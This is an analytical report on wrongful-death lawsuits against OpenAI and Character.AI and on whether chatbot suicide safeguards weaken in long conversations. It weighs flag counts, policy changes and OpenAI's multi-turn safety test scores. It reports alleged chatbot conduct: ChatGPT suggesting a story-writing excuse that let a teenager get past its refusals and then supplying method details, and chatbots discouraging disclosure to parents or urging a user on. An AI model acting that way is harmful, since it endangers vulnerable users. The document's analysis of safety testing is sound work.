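Judging only by the quotations, ChatGPT's replies got worse. But Adam's messages also changed, from a remark about anxiety in December to open preparations in April, and a fair test would compare replies to similar messages. The closest match is between the series of March messages announcing his death and the April message about his parents. ChatGPT suggested reaching out in response to the March messages, but not in the quoted part of its April reply. This supports the family's case, but not strongly, because the lawyers left out part of the April reply.

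### What the figures count

Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, six times as often. This ratio alone doesn't show that ChatGPT responded badly. A chatbot that gave a helpline in reply to every disclosure could easily have produced a similar ratio, because a reply that gives the number of the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline also mentions suicide, and ChatGPT tends to write more than a teenager does.

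The lawyers also report that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Just over half (196) scored 50% or less, and the lawyers don't state the minimum score for a flag. According to the original filing, quoted in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), the flags rose from two or three a week in December to over 20 a week by April.

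The weekly rates don't fit the total very well. Over the roughly 19 weeks from the start of December to April 11, 377 flags would average 20 a week. But a steady climb from two or three a week to just over 20 would produce little more than 200. To reach 377, a steady climb would have to end near 37 a week. "Over 20" may therefore be a considerable understatement, or the flags may have peaked in March.

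It is also unclear when the scores were produced. The lawyers write that OpenAI's systems scored every message in real time, but they published the figures in the first complaint, before they could have obtained OpenAI's internal records through discovery. OpenAI offers its moderation classifier to outside developers, so the lawyers could have run Adam's messages through it after his death. If they did, the flags would show what the classifier could detect, but not what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time. The Israeli broadcaster i24NEWS reported that OpenAI declined to say whether its automatic warnings had led to any further action or human review of his account.

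One failure seems unrelated to the length of Adam's conversations. The classifier gave his last photograph, which showed his preparations, a 0% risk of self-harm. The lawyers stress that months of earlier conversation should have made the photograph's meaning obvious. But if the classifier scored the image by itself, it would have given the same score on his first day of use.

A third set of figures comes from *OpenAI Deliberately Removed Suicide Prevention Safeguards Twice Before Teen's Death* (2025), a news alert that announced the amended complaint. The alert gives the number of "chats" a day and the percentage that contained self-harm language, while the amended complaint reports only a "tenfold increase" in such messages. "Chats" almost certainly means messages here, because the lawyers write elsewhere that Adam sent over 300 messages in a single day, and that he and ChatGPT exchanged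 more than 650. The last two columns below are calculated from the alert's figures, taking "a few dozen" as 36.

| Month in 2025 | Messages a day | With self-harm language | Number a day | Number a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | about 36 | 1.6% | 0.6 | 4 |
| March | 200 | 11% | 22 | 154 |
| April | 300 | 17% | 51 | 357 |

The share of messages with self-harm language rose about tenfold between January and April. The number of such messages rose almost ninetyfold, because Adam was also writing far more.

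The counts of Adam's messages about self-harm and the counts of flags probably measure different things, and one or both are probably imprecise. The four messages a week in January are close to the two or three flags a week in December, but the 357 messages a week in April are about 18 times the 20 or so weekly flags that the lawyers report for that month. Taken literally, the figures would mean that the classifier caught most of Adam's messages about self-harm in winter and about 6% of them in spring.

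The figure of 300 messages a day may be a peak. The lawyers describe it in one passage as the daily number by April and in another as the number on a single day in Adam's final weeks. If an ordinary April day had 100 messages, 17% of them would come to 119 a week. If the flags also reached about 40 a week, as their total suggests, the gap would shrink from eighteenfold to threefold. A word list could explain much of the remaining gap, because it would pick up any message containing a listed word, while a classifier is supposed to judge the message's meaning.

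The percentages might also include ChatGPT's replies. If the daily figures are averages, they imply about 1,240 messages with self-harm language in March and the first eleven days of April alone. That is more than three times the total number of flags on Adam's messages and almost six times his 213 mentions of suicide. It is much closer to the 1,488 mentions of suicide by Adam and ChatGPT combined. The resemblance could be a coincidence, and one message can mention suicide several times. The lawyers could settle this by publishing their counting method, which appears in neither the alert nor the amended complaint.

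Whatever the right number is, Adam was giving ChatGPT many more chances to fail, so his parents would have seen more bad replies over time even if ChatGPT was no more likely to fail in April than in January.

### OpenAI's answer and the family's reply

OpenAI filed its answer to the lawsuit on November 25, 2025. It called the death a tragedy but argued that a "full reading" of the chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot read them.

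OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. i24NEWS reports that this total includes directions to contact family members and other trusted people as well as emergency services. The claim is consistent with what his father, Matthew Raine, found in the chats. He saw helpline messages "again and again", particularly where Adam had asked for specific information about methods, according to a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer.

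OpenAI also argues that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, including recurring suicidal thoughts. The family's filing contains some support for this, since the lawyers quote him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This history is relevant to what caused his death, but not to whether ChatGPT's replies got worse between December and April, because it was the same in both months.

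The company's third argument is that Adam violated its terms of use by getting around the safeguards. Both sides agree that he claimed some of his questions were for a story, and that ChatGPT answered questions it had first resisted. The family replies that he got the idea from ChatGPT, which had offered to help if he was asking for a piece of writing. "The system told him how to trick it," one of their lawyers said, as quoted by NDTV. The lawyers also point out that ChatGPT acknowledged in the same message that he might be asking for personal reasons.

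On the quoted evidence, the family has the stronger argument here, because a safeguard is weak if a distressed teenager can get past it by repeating an excuse the chatbot has just suggested. But ChatGPT gave way after one more message, as it did in Alice Carrier's exchange about crisis lines, so the episode doesn't support the claim that safeguards weaken as conversations get longer. If Adam learned the excuse in March and used it from then on, the replies would have become less safe over the months because *his* messages had changed.

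The family's larger complaint is that directing Adam to seek help was not enough, even if OpenAI's count of 100 such directions is correct. Adam's father told reporters that his son needed an immediate intervention, not a "pep talk". The lawyers argue that the helpline messages gave a false impression of safety while ChatGPT kept the conversation going.

### The missing percentage

A Washington Post analysis of Adam's account, published in late December 2025, found that ChatGPT had issued 74 warnings against suicide and mentioned one method 243 times, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. The family's lawyers supplied the data, so the analysis isn't an independent check on their counts. The fact-checker PolitiFact also worked from portions of the transcript that the family had provided.

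The newspaper put Adam's use in March at five hours a day, while the lawyers put it at 3.7. By either estimate, he was spending several times as long with ChatGPT in March as he had in December. *Chatbots under lens*, a repost of a news story about the newspaper's analysis, puts his use in January at an hour a day. In that analysis, ChatGPT used words for suicide up to 20 times as often as Adam did, compared with six times over the whole period in the complaint. The higher figure covers a wider set of words and appears to describe only the later period, so both could be right.

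The 74 warnings are compatible with OpenAI's figure of more than 100. According to the Indian news site Storyboard18, the 74 were messages in which ChatGPT gave the suicide hotline between December and April. OpenAI also counts advice to turn to a relative or another trusted person, which would account for the rest. Comparing the 74 warnings with the 243 mentions of a method is less informative, because it compares a count of messages with a count of words. One long reply could mention the method five times, and a refusal might mention it too.

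The most important figure, the percentage of crisis disclosures that received a proper response each month, is missing from these numbers. Dividing the 100 directions by the 377 flagged messages gives 27% for the whole period. Dividing them by the roughly 1,240 messages with self-harm language in March and April gives 8%. Neither percentage can serve as a success rate, because nobody has shown that either group of messages consists of crisis disclosures or that the directions were replies to them. Even a sound figure for the whole period would not show how responses changed during it.

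The table below shows how different monthly patterns could produce the same totals. The monthly numbers are invented, but in every version they add up to 377 flagged messages and 100 directions to seek help. For simplicity, the table treats each flagged message as a crisis disclosure and each direction as a proper response to one.

| Month | Flagged messages | Directions, if the share held steady | Directions, if it fell | Directions, if it rose |
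|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | 10 | 3 (30%) | 9 (90%) | 0 (0%) |
| January | 60 | 16 (27%) | 40 (67%) | 6 (10%) |
| February | 92 | 24 (26%) | 30 (33%) | 14 (15%) |
| March | 165 | 44 (27%) | 18 (11%) | 55 (33%) |
| April 1 to 11 | 50 | 13 (26%) | 3 (6%) | 25 (50%) |

Each version fits both sides' headline totals. In the second, the safeguard collapsed. In the third, it improved as Adam's condition worsened, but half of his disclosures in April still got no proper response. The quoted messages make the third version hard to believe, but lawyers had good reason to quote the worst replies from the end of his life, so the quotations can't rule out the first.

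Neither the family nor OpenAI has published the monthly percentages. Accounts of the Washington Post's analysis report the 74 hotline messages as a total, without a monthly breakdown.

The two sides would also disagree about how to score many replies. OpenAI counts replies that direct the user to help. The family's lawyers want ChatGPT to end conversations about suicide automatically, so they would presumably fail a reply that gave Adam a hotline number and then invited him to keep talking. They cite a September 2025 open letter from clinicians, which recommended that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal statement by explaining that it isn't human and giving the 988 number. Even the sympathetic December reply didn't meet that standard.

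### Did OpenAI change the rules?

In the amended complaint, the lawyers blame OpenAI's two decisions to relax its instructions for how ChatGPT should handle suicide, which they say it made to keep people engaged. They call OpenAI's talk of safeguards weakening over many messages "a distraction", though they accept that this weakening "is certainly an issue with ChatGPT".

OpenAI's instructions for how its models should behave are in a document it now calls the Model Spec. Guidelines from July 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for certain kinds of content, including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". On May 8, 2024, OpenAI replaced them with a text that instructed ChatGPT to let users who raised mental-health topics feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources where applicable. The new text also included the instruction that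 ChatGPT "should not change or quit the conversation".

In the second change, on February 12, 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and put it under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations. According to the news alert, this downgraded the ban on encouraging self-harm. But Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, points out that the February text still included the rule that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and the lawyers acknowledge this in the amended complaint. They argue that the rule could not work alongside an instruction never to leave the conversation.

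The old rule may have been less strict than the lawyers claim. They read the 2022 guidelines as requiring a flat refusal to discuss suicide, but the passage they reproduce is about users who request inappropriate content, and a user who confesses to suicidal thoughts is not obviously requesting any. Carrier's case also counts against their reading, because ChatGPT allegedly gave her the helpline and other advice in March 2024, two months before OpenAI dropped the supposed rule.

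The May 2024 change can't explain a decline within Adam's record, because it came four months before he started using ChatGPT regularly and was in force for both his first crisis disclosure and his last. It might help explain why ChatGPT never ended a conversation with him, or why its replies were poor from the beginning. The lawyers are inconsistent about which change mattered more. In one paragraph they write that OpenAI removed the refusal rule in May 2024, and in another that it did so in February 2025.

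The February 2025 change is a better candidate, since it falls between the January and March figures. The lawyers directly link it to Adam's behavior, writing that after the change his use "skyrocketed" and his messages about self-harm multiplied. But these are changes in Adam's behavior, and a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have written more regardless of the instructions. He had also been paying for a ChatGPT subscription since at least January.

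The lawyers allege that ChatGPT failed to refer Adam to anyone in December and was already giving him information about methods by January. The February change came too late to have caused either failure. It could have made things worse afterwards, and the most harmful replies the lawyers quote do come from March and April. Testing this would require comparing replies from the weeks just before and just after February 12, but the news alert gives no figures for February, and the lawyers quote no exchange dated that month.

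The date of a new Model Spec may not be the date ChatGPT's replies changed. Ostrovsky describes the 2022 text as guidelines for training ChatGPT. If the Model Spec works in the same way, a new version would affect replies only once OpenAI had trained or updated the model to follow it, which might happen weeks before or after publication. The lawyers write as though ChatGPT changed on the day the document did. Discovery could show when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model Adam was using.

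According to Ostrovsky, the amendment changed the family's theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. A deliberate decision to drop a rule supports that theory better than a technical weakness in long conversations does. But the lawyers still use the technical weakness in their negligence claim. They cite OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can degrade, and argue that this flaw combined with the new instructions to create a "deadly feedback loop".

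The lawyers' best evidence for that flaw comes from OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o. The model scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests and 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation, which were reported in August 2025. That drop is serious for a product that people use in conversations, but the lawyers don't show that the two tests used the same requests.

### Where long conversations might come in

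In the amended complaint, the family's lawyers concede that Adam's logs show ChatGPT "often gave no warnings at all, not even in a first exchange". If they are right, the chance of an unsafe reply was already high when there was little or no earlier conversation to weaken the safeguard. That chance could still have risen as conversations grew longer, but the family would not need such a rise to explain what happened to him.

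None of the filings or reports gives the length of Adam's individual threads. The lawyers describe "thousands of chats" and sessions that ran past two in the morning, but neither detail shows how many threads he used. Jacob Irwin's burst of messages leaves the same uncertainty.

ChatGPT's memory feature makes it harder to tell whether the length of Adam's history weakened the safeguards. The feature was on by default, and Adam left it on. The lawyers report that it had stored his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". On the last night, ChatGPT referred to a date he had earlier chosen for his death, so the model had access to at least some of what he had told it. Yet the lawyers also allege that OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT to ignore the accumulated evidence and assume innocent intent in each new interaction. If that is true, the harm came from the model making too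 little use of his history. A length effect would require the history itself to have made the replies worse.

The log could help distinguish these explanations. If long threads were the problem, ChatGPT's replies should get worse as a thread goes on and recover when Adam starts a new one. If new instructions were the problem, replies should get worse in short and long threads alike around the time OpenAI updated the model. If the excuse about writing a story was the problem, replies should be worst wherever he used it. Checking this would require listing every crisis disclosure with its date, its position in its thread and the reply it received. Either side could probably make such a list, since the family's lawyers had enough of the log to count 1,488 mentions of suicide and OpenAI had enough to count more than 100 directions to seek help.

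## What do the Character.AI cases add?

Adam Raine got past some of ChatGPT's safeguards by claiming to be writing a story, whereas conversations on Character.AI are usually fiction from the first message. The families who sued Character.AI describe months of use, much as the families suing OpenAI do. But they mostly allege that the company never had adequate safeguards for suicidal users, so their cases offer little evidence that safeguards weaken as conversations get longer.

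### A crisis disclosure inside a story

A Character.AI user either picks an existing character or creates one by supplying a name and, optionally, a description, a greeting and some sample dialogue. A language model writes everything the character says after the greeting. Users can also invent personas for themselves. Sewell Setzer, the 14-year-old whose mother, Megan Garcia, filed the first suit, mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones* and used names such as "Daenero" for himself. Garcia's lawyers describe this setup in *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project, 2024) and allege that many characters, when asked, insist that they are real people.

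Crisis disclosures are hard to identify in role-play. A line about dying may express what the user feels, or it may only be something his character would say. A model continuing a story will tend to treat the line as dialogue, and a person who reads the log later may not be able to tell which it was.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a good reply, because a character can discourage self-harm without leaving the story. If a fictional queen begs a boy not to hurt himself, she isn't telling him where to get help, and she may be making him more attached to her. Graders might disagree about whether to pass that reply.

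The log may also be unreliable, because users can apparently edit a character's replies. The word "edited" then appears below the message, but Garcia's lawyers say they can't tell whether the original was more or less harmful, though they expect the company can. As far as they know, nobody edited the messages in the complaint that lack this label.

Staying in character could plausibly make a model less safe as a conversation gets longer. After a thousand romantic messages, the model's context contains a lot of romantic text and very little that would prompt it to step out of the role. But the character's description is there from the start, so the second reply could be just as unsafe as the thousandth. A fair test of the effect of length would have to keep the character, user, message and model the same.

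### Decay and an absent safeguard

A safeguard *decays* if the chatbot responds adequately to early crisis disclosures and less adequately to similar ones later, and it is *absent* if the chatbot never had an adequate way of responding. In an invented example, one chatbot replies unsafely to 5% of disclosures in the first hundred messages and 40% after a thousand, while another replies unsafely to 90% throughout. Only the first chatbot's safeguard decayed, but someone who read only the last page of each log might find equally unsafe replies in both.

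A case record can support the claim that safeguards weaken in long conversations only if it shows a safeguard working better earlier than later. If 90% of replies are already unsafe at the start, the rate can rise by at most ten percentage points, and a few quoted messages would never reveal so small a rise. Even a record of decline wouldn't prove that length was the cause, since the model or the user may also have changed. If a product had no safeguard to begin with, that is no evidence that safeguards in other products hold up in long conversations.

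### Sewell Setzer

Sewell started using Character.AI on April 14, 2023, two weeks after he turned 14, and died on February 28, 2024. His mother's lawyers allege that by May or June he had become withdrawn and quit his school basketball team, and that by August he was having serious trouble at school. Late in the year he began spending his snack money on a $9.99 monthly subscription. A therapist who saw him five times in November and December diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, but didn't know about Character.AI.

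On February 23, his parents took his phone away. He wrote in his journal that he couldn't stop thinking about "Dany", a character based on Daenerys Targaryen, and tried to reach the service on his mother's other devices. He found the phone five days later.

These details support the claim that Sewell became dependent on the product. But they describe changes in him, and his dependence could have grown even if the characters had replied the same way throughout. The lawyers' account of his use doesn't include his daily hours or the number of messages in any thread. He also talked to several characters under at least two usernames, so his ten and a half months of use can't all have been one conversation.

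The court papers describe two earlier exchanges with Dany about suicide or self-harm. In one, the lawyers allege, Sewell expressed suicidal thoughts and the character kept returning to the subject. It asked whether he had a plan, and when he said he was unsure it would work, it told him that was no reason not to go through with it. That reply was plainly unsafe, even within a story. Tech Justice Law also alleges that the chatbot repeatedly steered him back to suicide.

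The other exchange appears in the judge's May 2025 order, which is attached to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), her statement to a Senate subcommittee. Sewell promises that he won't do something, says he will keep living for Dany's sake and asks her not to hurt herself either. Dany promises, then asks him to be faithful to her. Sewell's words suggest that Dany had just asked him not to hurt himself. That would be a crisis response of a sort, though the quoted lines include no helpline.

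Neither the complaint nor the court's order dates these two exchanges, and their sequence matters because Dany's replies got worse if the promise came first and improved if it came second. The lawyers attached what they call a full transcript of one interaction between Sewell and Dany, but a single interaction can't show how the replies changed over ten months.

In the final exchange, Sewell promised Dany that he would come home to her, and she asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked what she would say if he could come right now, and she told him to do it. On its face, the exchange reads like two fictional lovers talking about a reunion. If these were his only messages that evening, the model could have recognized the danger only from his earlier messages. Its failure would then be making too little use of his history, as may have happened when ChatGPT allegedly helped Mathias Habib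 schedule a post.

But Garcia testified that her son sent other messages in the minutes before he died. Her lawyers had reviewed them, but she hadn't been allowed to because the company claimed they were confidential "trade secrets". In a September 2025 filing, the lawyers called one of these messages the most significant evidence so far, but the public copy omits its text. If he said openly that he was about to die, the fictional setting is a much weaker excuse for the chatbot's reply.

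Garcia told the senators that the platform had no mechanism to protect her son or notify an adult. The timing of the company's later changes gives her claim some support. According to Michigan Public (2024), Character.AI unveiled its helpline pop-up only after she sued, nearly eight months after Sewell's death. On the public evidence, his case looks much more like a missing safeguard than one that weakened over time. The undated promise is the main reason to doubt this.

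### Juliana Peralta

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died on November 8, 2023. Her family's suit was one of three that the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) announced in September 2025. According to The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025), her parents allege that she felt isolated when she began confiding in a character called Hero. Engadget's *Another lawsuit blames an AI company of complicity in a teenager's suicide* describes months of such conversations.

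Her mother told CBS News that Juliana would write that she wanted to die and couldn't keep going. Hero would tell her not to talk like that and say that he cared about her and would always be there. Her mother compared this to confiding in a wall.

By her mother's account, Juliana got much the same inadequate reply from Hero each time. Hero discouraged her from talking about suicide but did not direct her to anyone who could help. The mother only presumes that the messages came daily, and her summary could leave out a change in the replies. But she does not describe an early period when Hero responded better, so her account fits a safeguard that was missing from the start.

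The other two suits concern "Nina", a 15-year-old from New York, and "T.S.", a 13-year-old from Colorado, both of whom survived. The announcement describes both suits mainly as cases of sexual abuse by chatbots. The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025), which covers the Colorado suits, describes a teenager who became dependent after only a few weeks.

### The Texas families

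Two Texas families, represented by Garcia's lawyers, sued in December 2024 on behalf of J.F., 17, and B.R., 11. Their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) alleges that J.F., who is autistic, started using Character.AI around April 2023, when he was 15. Soon afterwards he stopped talking almost entirely, lost twenty pounds in a few months and began having panic attacks. His parents discovered the app on his phone that November.

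J.F.'s parents limited his screen time, apparently to two hours of free time a day. In the Florida case, the lawyers said that the average user spent two hours a day with Character.AI's chatbots in 2023. If J.F. kept to his parents' limit, he used the product no more than the average user. He may have exceeded it, though, since he had already hidden the app from his parents for months.

The lawyers allege that a character called Shonie brought up self-harm by telling J.F. that it had harmed itself. J.F. had disclosed nothing, so a measure of how chatbots answer crisis disclosures would miss this danger completely. When J.F. later wrote that he planned to show his parents his injuries so that they could help, a character allegedly replied that they didn't sound like people who would care.

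But another character asked him to promise not to hurt himself again and to "call a hotline or something" first. A third criticized him for thinking that self-harm would get him attention. The lawyers call the responses "uneven" and say these were the few examples his mother found of characters acknowledging how serious his self-harm was.

The replies therefore differed between characters, and the lawyers don't date them. If J.F. talked to the helpful character in May and the others in October, a log sorted by date would appear to show decay, but the cause could be the change of character. The lawyers' own explanation is that the product had no standard, system-wide response to self-harm. If so, the safeguard was absent, and any good advice a user got was luck.

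The published messages are also a small sample. The lawyers say these messages are a fraction of what the parents found and could capture, and that only the defendants have the rest.

B.R.'s family alleges much longer use. Newser's *Suit* (2024) reports that a chatbot allegedly exposed her to sexualized content for two years. This is a serious allegation about a child, but it concerns a different safeguard. The report also mentions no suicidal messages, so it gives no replies to compare.

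Garcia's lawyers also tested the product, in one case opening an account in June 2024 as a 13-year-old. In the Texas complaint, they claim that testing showed the characters consistently breaking Character.AI's own rules. If so, at least some of its safeguards failed for users without months of chat history, though a test by a plaintiff's lawyers is not neutral.

### What the settlements left sealed

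Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' conversations with users, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The company and Google, which Garcia also sued, asked the judge to dismiss claims that they had failed to make the technology safe for young users. Character.AI called Sewell's death tragic and said it took safety very seriously, while Google told CBS News that it had played no part in developing the product.

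These arguments don't help show whether the replies got worse, because a free-speech defense is the same whether an unsafe reply comes early or late in a conversation. In the Raine case, OpenAI at least gave its own count of the times ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help, which outsiders could compare with the family's figures.

Garcia reached a settlement with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, according to a court filing of January 7, 2026. ABC17 News reports that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, the same number of other suits as described above. The parties called the agreement a "settlement in principle" and did not disclose the terms, according to Dawn. The court dismissed the Florida case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit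 linked to teen suicide* (2026).

Discovery in the Florida case was due to run until May 4, 2026. In September 2025, Garcia's lawyers told the court that it was "far from complete". By then they had questioned both founders under oath, and one of them, Noam Shazeer, had handed over about 430 documents. But the lawyers obtained this material for a dispute over whether a Florida court could hear claims against him personally. As a result, much of the public argument is about boards and shareholdings.

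The public can read the selected chats, parts of Sewell's journal and the judge's order. The lawyers also filed spreadsheets of chat messages, but the public copy of their September brief leaves out the passages that quote those messages, along with much of the founders' testimony. One sentence in the brief cites both founders' testimony and begins "The platform lacked", but the next words are missing. The missing words might settle whether Character.AI had any safeguard that could have decayed. If the spreadsheets include dates, they could show the order of Sewell's disclosures and the replies.

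More evidence could still come from Kentucky, which sued Character.AI and its founders the day after the settlement filing. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first chatbot-harm case brought by a state. Florida sued OpenAI about five months later. Kentucky accuses Character.AI of preying on children and leading them to harm themselves. The families agreed to resolve only their own claims, so Kentucky can presumably still seek the company's records.

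### What recurs across the two products

| | Character.AI suits | OpenAI suits |
|---|---|---|
| When the alleged trouble began | within weeks or a few months of first use | after about three months for Raine, but 18 months or more for Irwin, Brooks and Carrier |
| Good crisis response described | one character told J.F. to call a hotline, undated | Carrier received a helpline and other advice in March 2024, before the replies she received in 2025 |
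| Role of fiction | usual from the first message | Raine claimed to be writing a story after ChatGPT first resisted |

In both sets of suits, the chatbot allegedly offered its own company instead of directing a suicidal person to other people. Hero told Juliana he would always be there, and ChatGPT offered to be the one to keep Alice Carrier company. In both, a chatbot allegedly discouraged a teenager from confiding in a parent. Character.AI was using its own model in 2023, and both Character.AI deaths described here came before May 2024, when GPT-4o became Carrier's default, so a fault peculiar to GPT-4o can't explain every case. Both products could share a tendency to please the user, but the same two legal organizations have helped bring suits against both companies, so some of the resemblance may reflect what those organizations look for.

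The length of use before the alleged trouble differs between cases. Sewell was noticeably withdrawn within about eleven weeks, far sooner than Irwin, Brooks or Carrier allegedly ran into trouble. The style of conversation may matter more, since he mostly talked to fictional characters, one of whom became his companion.

None of the public accounts of the Character.AI suits describes a case like Carrier's, in which a good early crisis response was followed by worse ones on known dates.

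## What have the companies admitted, denied and changed?

On August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. The company has logs that outsiders lack, so its statement is a good reason to suspect that length matters, but it gave no data on length. Its later tests include many long conversations, though readers can rarely compare them with short ones using the published scores.

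### What OpenAI conceded and what it disputes

In the August post, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that violates the safeguards. OpenAI discussed its classifiers' mistakes separately and didn't link them to conversation length.

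The example describes safeguards weakening, but "many messages over a long period" combines conversation length with duration of use, and the user may be asking for something quite different by the end.

Companies seldom volunteer that a safety feature gets worse with use, and OpenAI was in a position to know. But it did not name a model, give a failure rate or say how many messages it takes for the decline to begin. Its statement would be true whether unsafe replies rose from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 or from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2. OpenAI also didn't explain how it had learned of the problem. If its staff compared logs of long and short conversations, the safeguards may have failed more often in the long ones simply because those users were in worse crises.

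The admission was also less damaging to OpenAI than it looks. The company was accused of making design choices that had contributed to a teenager's death, and an unintended technical weakness is a milder explanation. That may be why the Raines' lawyers played the admission down. Still, it gave them material for their negligence claim, so OpenAI had little reason to invent the weakness.

OpenAI also acknowledged in the same post that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and that its specialized human reviewers handled threats to other people. Joshua Enneking's lawyers allege that ChatGPT told him a detailed, imminent plan would be reported to the police. If it did, the safeguard it described did not exist, by OpenAI's own account.

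OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It also rejects the idea that it wants to keep people talking, and claims elsewhere that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) asked readers to reserve judgment on the lawsuits because initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. None of these statements contradicts what OpenAI conceded about long conversations.

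### Did OpenAI test GPT-4o only with isolated prompts?

The Raines' lawyers allege that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated prompts. If they are right, the company released the model without knowing how well its safeguards would work in long conversations like Adam's.

The *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI's report on its safety tests of that model, contradicts the strictest version of the allegation. It describes work by outside "red teamers", people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, on topics that included self-harm. Ten of them tried single exchanges in the first phase, and thirty tried both single exchanges and longer conversations in the second. In the fourth and last phase, 65 testers held real-time voice conversations of several turns.

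These sessions are still weak evidence about months of use. A "multi-turn" conversation can be as short as two messages from each side. The testers were particularly concerned with risks from the new voice features. They had access from early March to late June 2024, so some of their testing came after the public had begun using GPT-4o, which became Alice Carrier's default model in May.

OpenAI's later documents give more support to the broader criticism. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) still measured resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around safeguards, by inserting a known jailbreak into a test request. OpenAI replaced this test only in March 2026, with attackers that adapt and escalate over several turns, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Adam adapted in this way, though more simply, when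 he used the story excuse after ChatGPT first resisted.

According to the same card, OpenAI's standard tests grade only the model's final reply. That reply may come after a long dialogue rather than a single prompt, but the dialogue is fixed, so the model can't influence where the conversation goes.

When OpenAI released GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, in August 2025, it also had no tests for emotional reliance or for signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced both. When OpenAI later ran them on the August version of its default model, the model scored 50.7% on the first and 27.3% on the second. Low scores were likely, because OpenAI had built the tests from cases that its models handled badly.

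The lawyers' allegation is overstated as a description of all OpenAI's testing, but it is probably closer to the truth about the routine, scored tests. GPT-4o's score of 73.5% in multi-turn tests, reported in August 2025, shows that OpenAI had such a test by then, but not that it had one before the release.

### What OpenAI has since measured

In October 2025, OpenAI announced a new set of long conversations, based on real-world scenarios and chosen because models were likely to fail in them. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in longer conversations. It also compared how versions of GPT-5 handled requests for self-harm or suicide instructions, and reported that the October version was safer and that its safety held up better over long conversations. This implies that an earlier version's safety held up less well, which is the closest OpenAI has come to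 reporting that safety weakens as conversations get longer. But refusing to give instructions is only one part of a crisis response, and a model could refuse every time without ever directing the user to help.

Choosing test cases that were hard for earlier models also exaggerates progress. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail in 10 of 100 conversations, but only five of those conversations are the same. On a test made up of the old model's ten failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 50%, although neither is safer overall. OpenAI warns that its error rates don't represent average use, and the same caution applies to the improvements it reports.

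According to the GPT-5.1 addendum of November 2025, the conversations in these difficult tests are typically very long, and OpenAI seeds them with bad replies from past models. This is a sensible way to create a worst case, because a language model may repeat faults in the text it continues. But it combines two possible causes of failure, the length of the conversation and the bad examples in it. Three bad replies might do as much damage in a conversation of ten messages as in one of 200. Separating the causes would require testing long conversations without bad replies and short ones with them.

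OpenAI adopted a more realistic test design in 2026. Its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes "dynamic" tests, in which the model and a simulated adversarial user respond to each other. OpenAI grades every reply from the model and reports the share that comply with its policies. It repeated the tests for the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The table gives the self-harm scores from three cards. "Thinking" models reason at length before they answer.

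| System card | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant models, March 3, 2026 | 84.5% | 92.0% | 91.1% | | |
| Thinking models, March 5, 2026 | 90.4% | 95.5% | | 97.7% | |
| Instant models, May 4, 2026 | 84.2% | 97.6% | 92.4% | | 91.3% |

The Thinking models improved with each version, but GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant both scored below GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI acknowledged the decline in GPT-5.3 Instant, although it had seen no increase in bad replies about self-harm when it tried the model online, and promised to investigate the discrepancy. Small differences deserve little weight because the score for GPT-5.2 Instant itself rose by 5.6 percentage points between the March and May cards. OpenAI cautions that scores for older models may vary because it tests their latest versions.

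These scores can't show whether replies become less safe as a conversation gets longer, because they average over all the replies. A score of 91% in conversations with 100 replies means an average of nine unsafe replies per conversation. Those nine could be spread evenly, or they could all come in the last 20 replies, where the failure rate would then be 45%. OpenAI grades each reply, so it could publish the scores by position in the conversation.

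The measure is also narrow. The blogger thezvi objects in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's mental-health tests measure whether a reply violated policy, when the important question is whether it helped or harmed the user. Juliana Peralta's mother made a similar complaint about Hero's replies.

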